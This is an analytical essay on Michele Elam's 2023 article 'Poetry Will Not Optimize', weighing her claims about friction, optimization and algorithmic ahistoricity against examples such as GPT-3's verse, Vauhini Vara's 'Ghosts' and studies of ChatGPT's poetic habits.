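# Michele Elam's "Poetry Will Not Optimize; or, What Is Literature to AI?"

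## The author, the journal issue and the state of AI when the essay was written

"Poetry Will Not Optimize; or, What Is Literature to AI?" is an essay by Michele Elam, a scholar of American literature at Stanford University. The journal *American Literature* published it in June 2023, in a special issue on artificial intelligence. The essay is about writing generated by language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Elam takes her main examples from GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. She argues that literature, especially poetry, resists the drive to optimize that shapes AI development, and she disputes technologists' claims about language and machine creativity.

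### Elam's route to AI

Elam came to the subject from the study of race. Her first book was *Race, Work, and Desire in American Literature, 1860–1930* (2003). She then wrote *The Souls of Mixed Folk* (2011), on race, politics and aesthetics in the new millennium, and edited *The Cambridge Companion to James Baldwin* (2015). According to Stanford HAI's staff profile, *Michele Elam*, she directed the university's program in African and African American Studies and was associate director of its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), where she is now a senior fellow. In her current book project, "Race Making in the Age of AI", she asks how the arts and humanities can frame questions of justice in new technology.

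Elam was fairly close to the industry she writes about. In Stanford HAI's 2020 interview *How AI and Art Hold Each Other Accountable*, given while she was associate director, she said that an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* had worried Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, so much that he experimented with removing "likes" from the app. In the episode, everyone lives by ratings from their social network. Elam argued that Mosseri had surely already read reports on the risks of "likes", and that it apparently took a drama to make him act. She held that the arts offer other ways of knowing the world, and motives other than profit. She was also hopeful about the partnership between AI and the arts, and suggested that AI might be "actively companionable".

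By then she was planning an undergraduate course on art and AI. A later feature on her teaching, Stanford Momentum's *Artful intelligence*, gives a more personal reason for her interest: she once found that she could not control how others used her image, and she has been wary of cameras ever since. In *Signs Taken for Wonders*, Elam (2022) had also argued that AI inherits narrow and racialized models of the human from earlier technologies, and the essay on poetry builds directly on that argument.

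### The special issue and "critical AI"

Rita Raley, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Jennifer Rhee, of Virginia Commonwealth University, edited the issue, which is volume 95, number 2 of the journal. Its theme is critical AI, a field of humanities and social research that studies AI's techniques together with their history, politics and culture. In their introduction, *Critical AI*, Raley and Rhee (2023) call it a field in formation. They say it differs from older criticism of technology in its close attention to data, algorithms, model design and prediction. They want critics to understand the techniques from the inside and acquire some hands-on skill.

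Raley and Rhee open with an artwork, Anna Ridler's *Myriad (Tulips)* (2018). Ridler took thousands of photographs of tulips over three months in the Netherlands and labeled each one by hand. She then used them to train a program that generated pictures of tulips that do not exist. Raley and Rhee compare her photographs with ImageNet, the large image collection behind much of modern computer vision, which anonymous online workers helped to label. Ridler exhibited her data under her own name, and her subject has a history in the Dutch tulip trade and its speculators. A data set has makers and a past, even when the people using it know nothing about them. Elam makes a related complaint about poems.

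The field has no single doctrine. Raley and Rhee asked six scholars for short statements, including two from the University of Sussex who set different priorities for critics. David Berry wants critics to begin by attacking magical thinking, including the idea that AIs are independent participants in social life, and to ask who owns and controls the machinery. M. Beatrice Fazi wants them to consider whether computation might be a mode of thought in its own right, one we may still lack the concepts to describe.

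Raley and Rhee group Elam's article with those of Evan Donohue, N. Katherine Hayles and Avery Slater, as work on machine-generated text that emphasizes narrative and poetics. They close with five lines of inquiry for the field: history, the human, knowledge, rhetoric and aesthetics, and the problem of interpreting what a model does. Elam's essay is most concerned with history, aesthetics and what counts as human.

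### The session in Seattle

Elam begins with a quotation about the January 2020 convention of the Modern Language Association (MLA), the main professional body for scholars of language and literature in the United States, held in Seattle. Wai Chee Dimock, then the editor of the association's journal *PMLA*, reported on session 388, "Being Human, Seeming Human", in the column *AI and the Humanities* (2020). Dimock describes a midsize room, not quite full, with people leafing through their programs and drifting in and out. The office of the MLA's executive director had arranged the session, the first of its kind, and four of the six speakers worked for Microsoft. The speakers discussed GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, and whether readers can always tell that an algorithm wrote a text, and whether anyone should mind.

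The panel was probably the first encounter with the technology for many in Elam's audience. Raley and Rhee remark in a note that literary scholars who had missed GPT-2 in the news might have learned of it there or from Dimock's column. It was odd, though, that most of the people explaining machine writing to a learned society devoted to literature came from a company with a commercial interest in it. In a 2021 letter to *PMLA*, *To the Editor*, Lauren Goodlad, a literary scholar at Rutgers University, thanked Dimock for starting the conversation and then asked how literature scholars were to evaluate such presentations, given that AI's loudest promoters include the world's most profitable companies and that its technical vocabulary misleads outsiders.

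The other two speakers, Mark Sample and Kathleen Fitzpatrick, came from the digital humanities. Fitzpatrick spoke last and published her talk as *Becoming Human*. She argued that the "human-seeming" agents engineers build resemble a representation of humans, based on the engineers' own ideas about what people are. Those ideas emphasize intelligence, because intelligence (or some version of it) is what engineers can model, and leave out kindness and empathy. She did not expect better conversational agents to help, any more than better scripts would have stopped her from copying the quarrels in television dramas when she was young. The short talk offers no evidence beyond examples, such as the users who tormented Microsoft's chatbot Tay, but it comes closest in the session to Elam's own position.

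Dimock's column is also a good starting point for an essay with "optimize" in its title because it uses the word approvingly. After a paragraph on GPT-2, Dimock turns to AI's possible effects on work (a Brookings Institution study had found people with graduate or professional degrees almost four times as exposed to AI as those with only a high school education) and then to climate change, where she largely sides with the engineers. She recommends a proposal by Lucas Joppa, Microsoft's chief environmental officer, for a "planetary computer" that would gather data on the world's ecosystems and run algorithms to "optimize" the planet's health. People would set the objective and computers would work out how to reach it. The humanities would supply what Dimock calls species literacy, an understanding of what sort of creature we have been, drawn from literature since *Gilgamesh*.

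None of this is about poems, and a reader could accept it for carbon emissions but reject it for poetry. But it gives literature a supporting role in a plan whose form engineers have already decided. Dimock also singles out Stanford's HAI as perhaps the most thorough attempt to bring the humanities into AI design. Elam was helping to run HAI that year, so the column concerns her own institution as well as her discipline.

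### What a language model does

Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A well-trained model puts nearly all the probability on "day" after "Shall I compare thee to a summer's", but spreads it over "door", "book", "window" and many others after "The poet opened the". To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. The pick is usually partly random, so one prompt (the user's starting text) can produce many different poems. A quoted GPT-3 poem is therefore only one of many that the prompt could have produced, and somebody may well have chosen it from several because they liked it best or found it most telling.

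The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that start out random and that training adjusts. During training the program runs through text that people have written, and at each position it computes probabilities for the next token and compares them with the token that actually stands there. It then shifts the parameters very slightly, so that the actual token would have received a higher probability. For a passage of *n* tokens, the quantity that training pushes down is

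$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

where $w_t$ is the token at position *t* and *p* is the probability that the model gave it in view of everything before it. *L* would be zero if the model had been certain of the right token every time, and it grows as the text becomes more surprising to the model.

This is optimization in the strict sense of adjusting a system or process to score as well as possible on a chosen measure. The formula has no term for who wrote a passage, when they wrote it, or what they went through to write it. These facts can affect the result only to the extent that they help predict the next word.

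OpenAI released part of GPT-2 in February 2019 and at first held back the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, citing the risk of misuse. In May 2020 it introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many. Both models had the same training task and the same basic design, the Transformer. Researchers had described this design in 2017. It lets a program weigh many earlier tokens at once, so an opening line can still influence a word further down the page. Hayles, in *Inside the Mind of an AI*, dates the release of GPT-3's beta version to July 11, 2020, and judges that the Transformer's full potential became visible only with GPT-3 and programs like it.

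For anyone interested in literature, the larger GPT-3 was mainly much more convenient than GPT-2. To make GPT-2 imitate a particular poet, people normally fine-tuned it, which means training it further on that poet's work. GPT-3 could often imitate the style from a prompt containing only a title, a name or a few lines. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who posted a large collection of GPT-3's fiction and verse online in 2020, found that it handled satire, fiction and poetry well but still did poorly on the common sense and factual knowledge that people find effortless after childhood. If that is right, poetry was among the first things the model did passably. An argument that poetry resists machines would then have to rest on what a poem is and what reading or writing one does for a person, rather than on machines being unable to produce poems.

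GPT-3 was also a closed system. Scholars could type prompts into OpenAI's own service and read the results, but they could not inspect the model's parameters. Raley and Rhee see a further difficulty in that such text has no proper author. Someone can claim it afterwards, but Raley and Rhee think the training data, prompt and output are by then so entangled that it is essentially impossible to settle whose words they are or who is responsible for them.

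### What came after August 2022

Raley and Rhee write that the issue takes account of the situation before August 2022. It came out ten months later, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late November 2022. *AI and the University as a Service* recalls that campuses responded with a flurry of bans, a return to blue books (the booklets in which American students write exams by hand), and many insistent announcements that the student essay was dead. Colin Milburn, another of the scholars whom Raley and Rhee asked for a statement, partly anticipated this in the issue, writing that average undergraduate prose and average AI prose were already getting much harder to tell apart.

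OpenAI gave ChatGPT preference tuning, further training that pushes a model towards answers people rate highly. The original GPT-3 simply continued whatever text it received, in whatever style seemed likely. A tuned model is trained first to predict text and then to satisfy requests in ways people approve of. This dates Elam's examples, since a later model's poems may not have the same faults as GPT-3's. It also makes her general target easier to see, because a measure based on people's ratings is much closer to a theory of good writing than next-word prediction was, and a critic can ask whether that theory is sound.

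The debate about poetry shifted too. Seth Perlow reports in *Generative Theories, Pretrained Responses* (2024) that friends in the poetry world now concede that these models can write poems on demand, but insist that the verse lacks style, or emotion, or creativity, "or something".

### The thesis and the order of the argument

Technologists often present AI as an aid to creativity because it makes creative work quicker and easier. Elam objects that poetry depends on friction, meaning the slowness, difficulty and ambiguity that make a reader or writer stop and think. Product designers usually try to remove this friction. She also argues that a model treats a text as data like any other and so loses the text's historical setting, which she calls algorithmic ahistoricity. The resulting verse may keep the form of a poem but lose its meaning.

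Knowt's *Poetry Will Not Optimize; or, What is Literature to AI*, an unsigned set of study notes, roughly outlines the essay. After the MLA session and the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, Elam considers how AI tools affect ideas of style and authorship, engaging with the writer Stephen Marche, among others. She then contrasts literature with data and argues for friction. Next, she discusses algorithmic ahistoricity, using as her chief example a poem that GPT-3 generated from the work of Maya Angelou. She is more generous in the following part, where she allows that a model can help a writer as a kind of mirror, by exposing clichés. The last part covers originality and whether artists get paid.

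## Why the essay says poetry cannot be optimized

Elam makes this argument in a section titled "Fiction as Friction". She had published a shorter version three months earlier in Stanford HAI's *Generative AI* (2023), a collection of brief statements by Stanford scholars. There she asks whether efficiency, speed and the "so-called blessings of scale" should govern creative work, and replies that poetry does not optimize and fiction is not frictionless. Her example is Toni Morrison, whose prose makes readers slow down, pause and go back. Elam's students submitted an excerpt from Morrison's novel *Beloved* to Grammarly, a program that suggests corrections to writing. Morrison's prose draws and plays on African American Vernacular English, and Grammarly tried to change her sentences into standard English. Elam thinks the corrections robbed a rich passage of its power.

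In outline, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Optimizing needs a measure that someone has fixed before the work begins.
2. A poem or novel affects readers partly through indeterminacy (it leaves open what it means), through rereading, and through friction.
3. Nobody can specify those effects beforehand, because they depend on what readers do with the text and what they find in it the second or third time.
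4. So a higher score does not in itself make a better poem.

The Grammarly experiment fits these steps well. The program's designers decided in advance what correct English looks like, and Morrison departs from it on purpose in *Beloved*. A user who accepted every suggestion would raise the score and spoil the book. But the experiment tests only one measure on one novel, and nobody designed that measure for novels. To justify her title, Elam needs the much bigger claim that no measure could be used to optimize poetry.

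The argument's weak point is its premise that optimization needs a measure fixed in advance. In preference tuning, people compare two outputs and pick the one they like better. Nobody has to define a good poem, and a rater, like an editor, can prefer one without being able to say why. Second Voice's *Only Broken Vessels Prove the Clay* quotes a conversation in which the economist Tyler Cowen and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, graded AI poetry on a scale from 1 to 10. Cowen expected models to reach 8.8 within a few years but doubted that they would ever reach 10, the level of Pablo Neruda's best poems. Altman replied that they would reach it, "and you won't care". Both men assume that poems can be graded and that models can improve towards a higher grade.

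Elam can answer by appealing to friction. If raters read each output once, and quickly, training will reward poems that please on a first reading. A poem that baffles its readers at first and becomes indispensable to them a year later would lose most of these comparisons. A patient developer might narrow this gap between ratings and literary value, for instance by paying good readers to spend months with the poems. The argument explains why the usual measures suit poetry badly, but it does not rule out a better one.

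Elam seems to leave open whether poetry could be optimized. At the end of the shorter version, she asks whether generative AI can live up to what people have long considered the pinnacle of human achievement, and answers, "Maybe. Maybe not. Definitely not yet." That is a judgment on the models of early 2023. If poetry could not be optimized even in principle, better models would make no difference.

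### Three meanings of "optimize"

Part of the trouble is that "optimize" can mean lowering a model's prediction error, making a product quick and effortless, or saving a writer labor. Someone can do any one of these without the others.

Suppose a model is predicting the last word of "The poet opened the door" and gives "door" a probability of 0.5. By the formula given earlier, its prediction error, or loss, on that word is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. After more training it gives "door" a probability of 0.9, and the loss falls to −ln 0.9 = 0.11. Training has improved the model without changing the sentence. The loss measures only how well the model predicts the text, not why somebody wrote it.

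Researchers often average the loss over a passage and raise *e* to that power, which gives a figure called perplexity. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, as if the model were hesitating between two equally likely words, and a loss of 0.11 to about 1.1, hardly any hesitation at all. North Sea Poets' *Metrics* applies the idea to James Wright's poem "Lying in a Hammock at William Duffy's Farm in Pine Island, Minnesota". The speaker describes a butterfly, cowbells and a hawk, and then ends: "I have wasted my life." This last sentence has the lowest perplexity in the poem, though it is one of the most surprising lines in the canon. The words are ordinary and follow one another predictably. The shock comes from his saying them there, after the butterfly and the hawk. (The poem is famous, so a model that met it in training may also be predicting the line partly from memory.)

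This supports Elam's conclusion, but it rebuts a view that almost no one holds, since developers do not offer prediction error as a measure of how good a poem is. Low error also does not make a model's own writing bland, because a model that predicted human writing perfectly would give strange poems the probability they actually have. The formula has no term for grammar either, yet GPT-3 learned grammar very well, so a quality the formula omits may still appear in the output. Public Seminar's *Who's Afraid of the Large Language Model* (2024) similarly argues that the ability to produce patterns that we may choose to recognize as poetic emerges "without specific direction" from a general capacity to make patterns in language.

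Effortless products are a better target for criticism. The Hedgehog Review's *An Appeal for Friction Writing* (2021) traces the fashion for "frictionless" design to Mark Zuckerberg, who had used the word about Facebook ten years before. It argues that scholars who write about current events need more hesitation and reconsideration than they usually allow themselves. Some design researchers would agree that friction can be useful. According to *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), Amazon's One-Click button encourages impulse purchases by removing useful pauses from shopping, whereas waiting periods make people reflect before they commit. But the paper also describes friction worth removing, as when timely text messages help people get flu shots. For a designer, then, friction is something to add or remove depending on the purpose.

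Software could even add friction to writing. *Making Writing Harder*, an essay on computer-mediated authorship, considers how algorithms should care for people, using the care that literature and composition teachers have for their students as a model. Grammarly does slightly better than Netflix by that standard, because it is at least built on a view of what people ought to change, whereas Netflix shows them what it predicts they will watch.

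Elam's main targets are effortless products and saved labor. Efficiency and speed, which she names in her opening question, belong with those two. Scale belongs with prediction error, because larger models trained on more text predict better. Elam treats effortless products, saved labor and lower prediction error as one thing, and so moves from criticizing how companies design and sell writing tools to judging what a trained model can write. The criticism does not establish that judgment, because a model can be trained to predict well without being meant to save labor. For example, Stephanie Dinkins's *Not the Only One*, which Raley and Rhee discuss, is a conversational AI in the form of a sculpture. Dinkins trained it on oral histories from herself, her aunt and her niece. The training presumably lowered a prediction error, as it does for other language models, but nobody would describe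 the project as a way to save time.

### Creativity and toil

Technologists have claimed that AI enhances artists' creativity and that it frees them from toil. Emad Mostaque, the founder of the image-generation company Stability AI, made the crudest version of the first claim. Elam quotes him in the Stanford HAI collection as saying that AI would relieve a "creatively constipated" world and have everyone "pooping rainbows". She also quotes the phrase "blitzscaling creativity" from an article by the investor Reid Hoffman on the image generator DALL-E. Blitzscaling is Hoffman's word for growing a business very quickly.

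Other versions are more restrained. In Stanford HAI's *Artists' Perspective* (2021), a report on a conference where Elam also spoke, Carol Reiley of the startup DeepMusic.ai says the company is trying to help "creatives become super-creative". Writing as a senior OpenAI executive, Murati reports in *Language & Coding Creativity* (2022) that machines are rapidly gaining an understanding of language and that this has led to many creative and business applications.

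Elam objects that after centuries of debate nobody has a settled definition of creativity, so claims to speed it up carry "more than a whiff of hubris". This is not a strong objection on its own, because people can encourage things they cannot define, as teachers of creative writing do.

Elam's reply to the claim about toil is better. In the Stanford Momentum profile, she says the claim treats the care, time and reflection in artists' work as a burden on them. For many artists, she says, the meaning and value of the work are "expressed through the process, not incidental to it". By contrast, Christopher Manning, a computer scientist who wrote for the same Stanford collection, places language models in the long history of automation making life easier, and mentions washing machines. He grants that models will not write like Morrison but expects "very competent prose". A washing machine is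 useful because nobody wanted to do the scrubbing and the shirt comes out just as clean. But a poet who spends an afternoon choosing between two words may be finding out what she means, and if a program chooses for her, she gets a finished line without finding that out. A writer in Lit Hub recalls hearing a blunter version of the labor-saving view in a Providence bar in 2019, when a man with a doctorate in Latin American literature said that robots should write poetry "so that people won't have to".

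Some of Elam's Stanford colleagues make similar arguments about other kinds of writing. In the same collection, the political scientist Rob Reich argues that students who let a model write their essays are not learning to think. Daniel Ho, a law professor, discusses a Colombian judge who consulted ChatGPT on a case and said such tools could "optimize the time spent writing judgments". Ho thinks this is the wrong objective, because public trust in a court depends on a fair process as well as on the outcome. Wang argues in *GenAI Art Is the Least Imaginative Use of AI Imaginable* that people who see AI only as a labor-saving tool misunderstand why anyone creates. These arguments strengthen Elam's point about process but also make it less specific to poetry, since a student essay may need its writer's slow thinking when a greeting card verse may not.

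Friction is also sometimes just an obstacle. Percy Liang, another computer scientist in the collection, writes that for almost all of history only experts could make literature, art and music, and that the new models lower the barrier. He also calls the prospect terrifying. The novelist and journalist Vauhini Vara quotes a blunter defense in a magazine essay, reposted as Circo del Herrero's *Confessions of a Viral AI Writer*. It comes from Elizabeth Ann West, who writes *Pride and Prejudice* spinoffs and was then paid by Sudowrite, a company that sells AI software to fiction writers. West said she was proud to be "a criminal against the arts" if everyone could now write the book they had dreamed of. Elam writes of "many" artists, which leaves room for people like West's readers. But she doubts the sellers' motives, and asks whether talk of "democratization" gives companies cover for releasing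 products before they have done the slow work of making them safe.

It also matters whose labor the machine saves. In May 2023 Elam and two colleagues held a symposium, announced in Stanford HAI's *Creativity in the Age of AI* (2023), on technology that was "putatively automating creativity". The illustrator Steven Zapata told the audience how hard it was to find work when clients could turn to image generators trained on his art without credit, consent or payment. In his case the client saves money by not hiring the artist. DeepMusic's composers, by contrast, found the tools surprisingly hard to learn, and a single person or instrument often couldn't play the AI teams' music. The technology gave them more work, which they seem to have welcomed.

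At a conference on storytelling and AI that she attended before joining HAI, Elam found that many technologists treated stories as marketing, a way to "control the narrative" about their products. Such a story succeeds when the audience leaves with the intended message, so its makers can decide in advance how to measure success and test drafts against that measure. Literary fiction, as Elam describes it, allows several readings and sends people back to the text. We can't generalize from her memory of one conference to how most technologists think, but it shows what kind of writing suits optimization.

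### AI as an interlocutor

Elam grants AI one useful role, as an interlocutor that exposes a writer's clichés. This is plausible because a model learns which words usually follow which. If a writer types the first half of a sentence and the model supplies the ending she had planned, she learns that many people would have written it. She can then look for something else, though she still decides what to keep. An accurate prediction helps her by showing her what to avoid, and it makes the writing slower.

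The concession falls between two familiar views of the technology. In *Robots Write Experimental Poetry*, Abramovich quotes the writer Stephen Marche, who used GPT-3 to write new verse in the style of Samuel Taylor Coleridge for *The New Yorker* and called it a tool that "does not think or feel". Elam, in the short version of her argument, questions whether AI is a neutral tool like a pen or a paintbrush. She is right that it differs from a pen, because a program that suggests the next word draws every user towards what is common in its training text. Such a program is still useful as an interlocutor to a writer who is prepared to disagree with it.

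In 2021 Elam was more welcoming toward AI. At the conference where Reiley spoke, Elam said that AI could "unmake poetry as a special mark of humanity" and so take some pressure off the people who write and read it. She also called interpretation an event we take part in together. By 2023 she was less welcoming but had not reversed her position. Her idea of interpretation is useful for addressing the hardest case her argument faces.

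### Vauhini Vara's "Ghosts"

Vara published "Ghosts", nine short stories about her sister's death, in *The Believer* in 2021. According to Lit Hub's *Chatbot vs. Writer*, she had previously found the subject unapproachable. She wrote the opening sentences of each story, which are set in bold, and GPT-3 wrote the rest. She and her editor added some paragraph breaks and shortened a few of the stories, but otherwise left the program's text alone. In her introduction, reposted as Vara (2024), she says that she first gave GPT-3 a single, rather rote sentence and got clichés back. As she tried to write more honestly, the program's text seemed to become more honest too. Knowt's notes on Elam's essay mention AI assisting in personal reflection but never name Vara, so they do not establish that Elam discusses "Ghosts".

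Up to this point, Vara's experience is very close to what Elam allows. The machine reflected a stale sentence back to its author, and she wrote a better one. But in a later passage that Longreads reprints, Vara says GPT-3 produced the best lines in "Ghosts". She had written about going with her sister to Clarke Beach, near their home in the Seattle suburbs. GPT-3 continued with a drive home and a red light, where the sister takes the narrator's hand, "the hand I write with, the hand I am writing this with". Vara's essay is about the impossibility of reconciling the person she was beside her sister with the person left behind. The hand belongs to both selves, and for Vara this made the impossibility physical. She had often heard that a machine without a body could never write quite like a human, but GPT-3 had moved her with a sentence about the most important experience of her life.

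Vara is an accomplished novelist and was as well placed as any reader to find the line false, so the objection that she was easily impressed is weak. Personal Anthology's *'Ghosts' by Vauhini Vara* does rate the prose lower, finding that the AI's work is not "good" in any conventional sense and that the piece is "more about the process than the prose". But Counter Craft's *Processing* ranks "Ghosts" among the first and still the best AI-assisted essays, and *The Best American Essays* reprinted it in 2022.

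Elam's argument about labor easily holds in this case. Vara still had to do the work of writing about her sister when she used GPT-3. She kept returning to a subject she had avoided for years, and each time she had to say more. A person who wanted an essay about grief in ten seconds could have stopped at the first set of clichés. Elam's argument about effortless products also holds, since Vara made a product that could finish her sentences part of a slow and painful process.

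The claim about what a model can write is harder to defend. GPT-3, a program trained to lower its prediction error, produced a sentence that Vara, an expert reader, thought better than her own. Elam could answer that Vara supplied the meaning, since GPT-3 had no sister and no hand, and could not have known whether that drive ever took place. The sentence is powerful because of who is reading it and because of the true sentences before it, as one would expect if interpretation is a shared activity. This is a good answer, but readers of human poems also bring their own losses to the page, and they do not usually conclude that the poet contributed nothing. If context can give a line meaning, an optimized line can have meaning too, provided that somebody puts it in the right place.

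Vara's own practice suggests how much context matters when presenting AI writing. In De-Canon's *Artist Profile*, she says she decided early on that anything she published with AI would have to be partly about what it means for AI to write. Colella, in *The language of the digital air*, finds that AI writing presented as memoir, poetry or fiction tends to come with an unusual amount of framing text, such as introductions and notes on method. In "Ghosts", bold type shows exactly where Vara's writing stops and the program's begins, so when readers reach the hand at the red light, they know that no one remembered it.

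## What happens to history and race when literature becomes data

Readers of "Ghosts" can see which sentences Vara wrote and know that her sister was real, but a model in training has much less information about its texts. Elam calls the loss of a text's historical setting "algorithmic ahistoricity." It begins when a company combines writing by people who lived centuries apart and wrote for different communities into one training set. The set may include a poem's date or its author's name, but only as more words. The model learns which words tend to go together, and training rewards it for keeping one community's usage apart from another's only where doing so improves prediction. When a user asks for a poem in some style, the program produces wording that is likely for that style. Whatever first led people to write that way, such as a law or a funeral, need not affect the result.

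Gwern came across an unusually literal case in 2020. GPT-3 had produced some stanzas on time and ruin that he thought remarkable. He checked the opening, found it original and assumed the rest was too. When he later searched for every line, he found that GPT-3 had mixed new lines with lines and whole stanzas from at least four poems by Byron, Longfellow and Wordsworth. Wordsworth was mourning the lost intensity of childhood and Byron was joking about ink and fame in a comic epic, but in GPT-3's version their lines share one solemn tone.

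Some historical facts do appear in a model's output, though not always in the right order. *GPT-3 meets “Kubla Khan” and the results are interesting* (Benzon, 2020) examines another of Gwern's experiments. Gwern prompted GPT-3 with a heading about classic poems rewritten by an AI, then the title, Coleridge's name, the first five lines and the word "I". He told Benzon that without the "I", GPT-3 would have continued with the original, which it had memorized. GPT-3 repeated the phrase "sunless sea" twice and then described Coleridge himself, writing in a cavern that was "his Dawl, his Malta". Coleridge did live in Malta, in 1804 and 1805, but by his own account he composed "Kubla Khan" in 1797. If the reference is not a coincidence, GPT-3 had learned a fact about the poet's life but placed it several years too early.

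Benzon was more interested in the poem's structure. After line 36 of 54, Coleridge shifts abruptly from Kubla's gardens to a "damsel with a dulcimer" and a speaker who calls himself "I". The first part has only four pronouns, none of them "I", so Benzon wondered whether Gwern's extra word had disrupted GPT-3's output. Even a one-letter change to a prompt may affect the output, which matters when a critic quotes only one.

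### The Maya Angelou poem

Elam's chief example is verse that GPT-3 generated from Maya Angelou's work. This example seems to have supplied the essay's first title, because Elam announced in a note to "Signs Taken for Wonders" a forthcoming article called "GPT-3 in 'Still I Rise!': Why AI Needs Humanists". According to unsigned notes on Knowt, her complaint is that although GPT-3 can write in many styles, it merges distinct vernaculars and cultural references, and its output lacks the cultural depth of its source.

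A model can learn to imitate much of Angelou's "Still I Rise" (1978) from the words alone. The early stanzas have four lines each, the second line rhymes with the fourth, and the speaker compares herself to dust, moons and tides. But the poem opens "You may write me down in history / With your bitter, twisted lies", and its force depends on who "you" and "me" are. When the speaker asks whether "you" wanted to see her with "Bowed head and lowered eyes", she is describing a posture that white Americans had long demanded of Black Americans. Without that history, the question could be addressed to anyone who had been unkind, and the refrain is a slogan about self-confidence. Elam picked an example that suits her argument very well, because the poem is also about what she fears, somebody else writing a Black woman's history for her.

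Benzon tried a similar experiment with a less famous poet. His *GPT-3 writes two sonnets, sorta’. The first is better than the second* (2020) describes a contest modeled on the legend of John Henry, the Black railroad worker who raced a steam drill. Hollis Robbins, who had written a book on the African American sonnet, chose Marcus Christian as the human contestant. GPT-3 received the first two lines of Christian's "The Craftsman" and added only six more, well short of a sonnet's fourteen. Its addition ended with a drum that "Can never be made into a bell". A reader who believed Christian had written this could find much Black history in it, taking the drum for Africa and the bell for the church, but GPT-3 may just have followed one instrument with another.

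A single generated poem can show that GPT-3 sometimes produced verse of this kind, but not how often, or that it was incapable of anything better. Gwern thought people were too quick to announce failures, and argued that the question is "not whether a given prompt works, but whether any prompt works". On one language test, GPT-3 scored below chance until people found better prompts, which raised its score above 70%. With poetry, Gwern estimated that he had to read three to five samples to get one worth showing. Even he, an admirer, discarded most of the samples, and a critic who chose from those discards would give a much worse impression of GPT-3's poetry.

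Literary scholars can defend arguing from one case. *Provocations from the Humanities for Generative AI Research* (2025) explains that humanities researchers build their analyses of whole systems from specific objects, such as a poem. This works if the critic can say what connects the object to the system. Elam can point to the training measure, which does not reward historical understanding as such, though a model can still learn things the measure does not directly reward, as GPT-3 did with grammar. Her example illustrates the argument well, but showing how widespread the problem was would require counting cases.

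### Counting the habits of a style

In their quantitative study *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?*, Walsh, Preus and Gronski (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two models behind ChatGPT, for poems in 24 forms or styles and on about 40 subjects, using three wordings of the request. They compared the resulting 2,880 poems from each model with 3,692 poems from the websites of the Poetry Foundation and the Academy of American Poets. They counted some of the website poems under more than one form.

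| Measure | Human poems | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanzas that have four lines | 16.7% | 66.8% | 59.6% |
| Poems with at least one rhyme | 65.0% | 90.2% | 89.5% |
| Average share of lines that rhyme | 29.5% | 63.9% | 65.2% |
| Poems mainly in iambic meter (hand-checked sample) | under 40% | almost 74% | about 53% |

Iambic meter alternates unstressed and stressed syllables, and most English verse used it before the twentieth century. The models defaulted to it, and to rhymed four-line stanzas, even when the request called for something else. When Walsh and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a limerick of social commentary, it wrote five rhymed four-line stanzas. "Echo" or "whisper" appeared in 75% of GPT-4's poems.

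The models also used "we" more than the human poets did, and "I" less. A model could match the form of "Still I Rise" almost by default, because the poem is already in rhymed quatrains, but the difference in pronouns may matter. The poem's speaker uses "I" to accuse a "you", and a version that used "we" instead would lose that accusation.

Leaving outliers aside, all of GPT-4's sonnets had exactly 14 lines, while some of the human poets' sonnets didn't. Bino A. Realuyo ends a 15-line poem with the words "a rebellion, the fifteenth line of a sonnet". His joke depends on centuries of 14-line sonnets, and a model that always stops at 14 lines has learned the rule without using that history.

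These numbers show that the two models had narrow habits, but they are weaker evidence of why. The human poems came from many poets over hundreds of years, and one poet's collected works would also look fairly uniform beside them. Both models had gone through preference tuning, unlike the original GPT-3, so the sameness may reflect what raters liked more than any mixing of histories in the training set. The prompts also named no poets. When Walsh and colleagues did name authors in related experiments, the results seemed to shift and become more complex. Elam's example involves a named poet, so the study doesn't test it directly, and both models are now long out of date.

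In earlier work, Walsh and colleagues found that GPT-4 had probably memorized 41% of a sample of poems from the same two websites. They also cite D'Souza and Mimno, who found that the best predictor of whether ChatGPT had memorized a poem was its inclusion in a 1983 Norton anthology. The poems ChatGPT memorized therefore reflect the judgments of a few editors from forty years earlier, with no sign that anyone had made those judgments.

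The study did not measure dialect, which is central to Elam's complaint about merged vernaculars. In "Signs Taken for Wonders" she cites a 2017 paper by Su Lin Blodgett and Brendan O'Connor, who found that language-identification software did worse on tweets in African American English. If a company uses such software to select English text for training, some text in that dialect will be left out. The model would then write the dialect badly because it had too few examples, a different problem from blending it with other dialects and an easier one to fix.

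### Race as a process and race on a menu

"Signs Taken for Wonders", Elam's 2022 article in *Daedalus*, supplies the theory behind the Angelou example. She begins with the historian Henry Adams, who saw the giant dynamos at the Paris world's fair of 1900 and felt that one might pray to them. She writes that GPT-3 is our dynamo. The fairs of that period ranked peoples as well as machines, and Chicago's 1893 fair had "ethnic villages" that presented some races as less advanced than others. Elam finds the same idea of progress in an industry that talks only about the next new thing, and she objects that training sets reduce messy histories to "static data points". These are separate complaints, because an industry could forget its own past and still build models that preserve other people's histories.

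Elam takes her account of race from the sociologists Michael Omi and Howard Winant, who define racial formation as the process by which racial categories are "created, inhabited, transformed, and destroyed". On this view, a person's race depends partly on what others call them and partly on what they call themselves, within institutions that attach consequences to racial categories. Elam therefore asks who benefits when somebody classifies a person by race at a particular time and place.

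Generated Photos, a service that sells AI-made portraits of people who do not exist, promises "infinitely diverse" faces. Customers set the age, hair length, eye color, emotion and skin color, and choose a race from a short list: Asian, African American, Black, Latino, European/white. Another app, Ethnicity Estimate, claims to calculate the percentages of a person's ethnic heritage from a photograph and uses nationality as a proxy for ethnicity. Elam does not think finer categories or more accurate software would help, because the meanings of "dark" and "light" depend on who is using the words. She says the meaning of race emerges from social relations, "not light frequencies".

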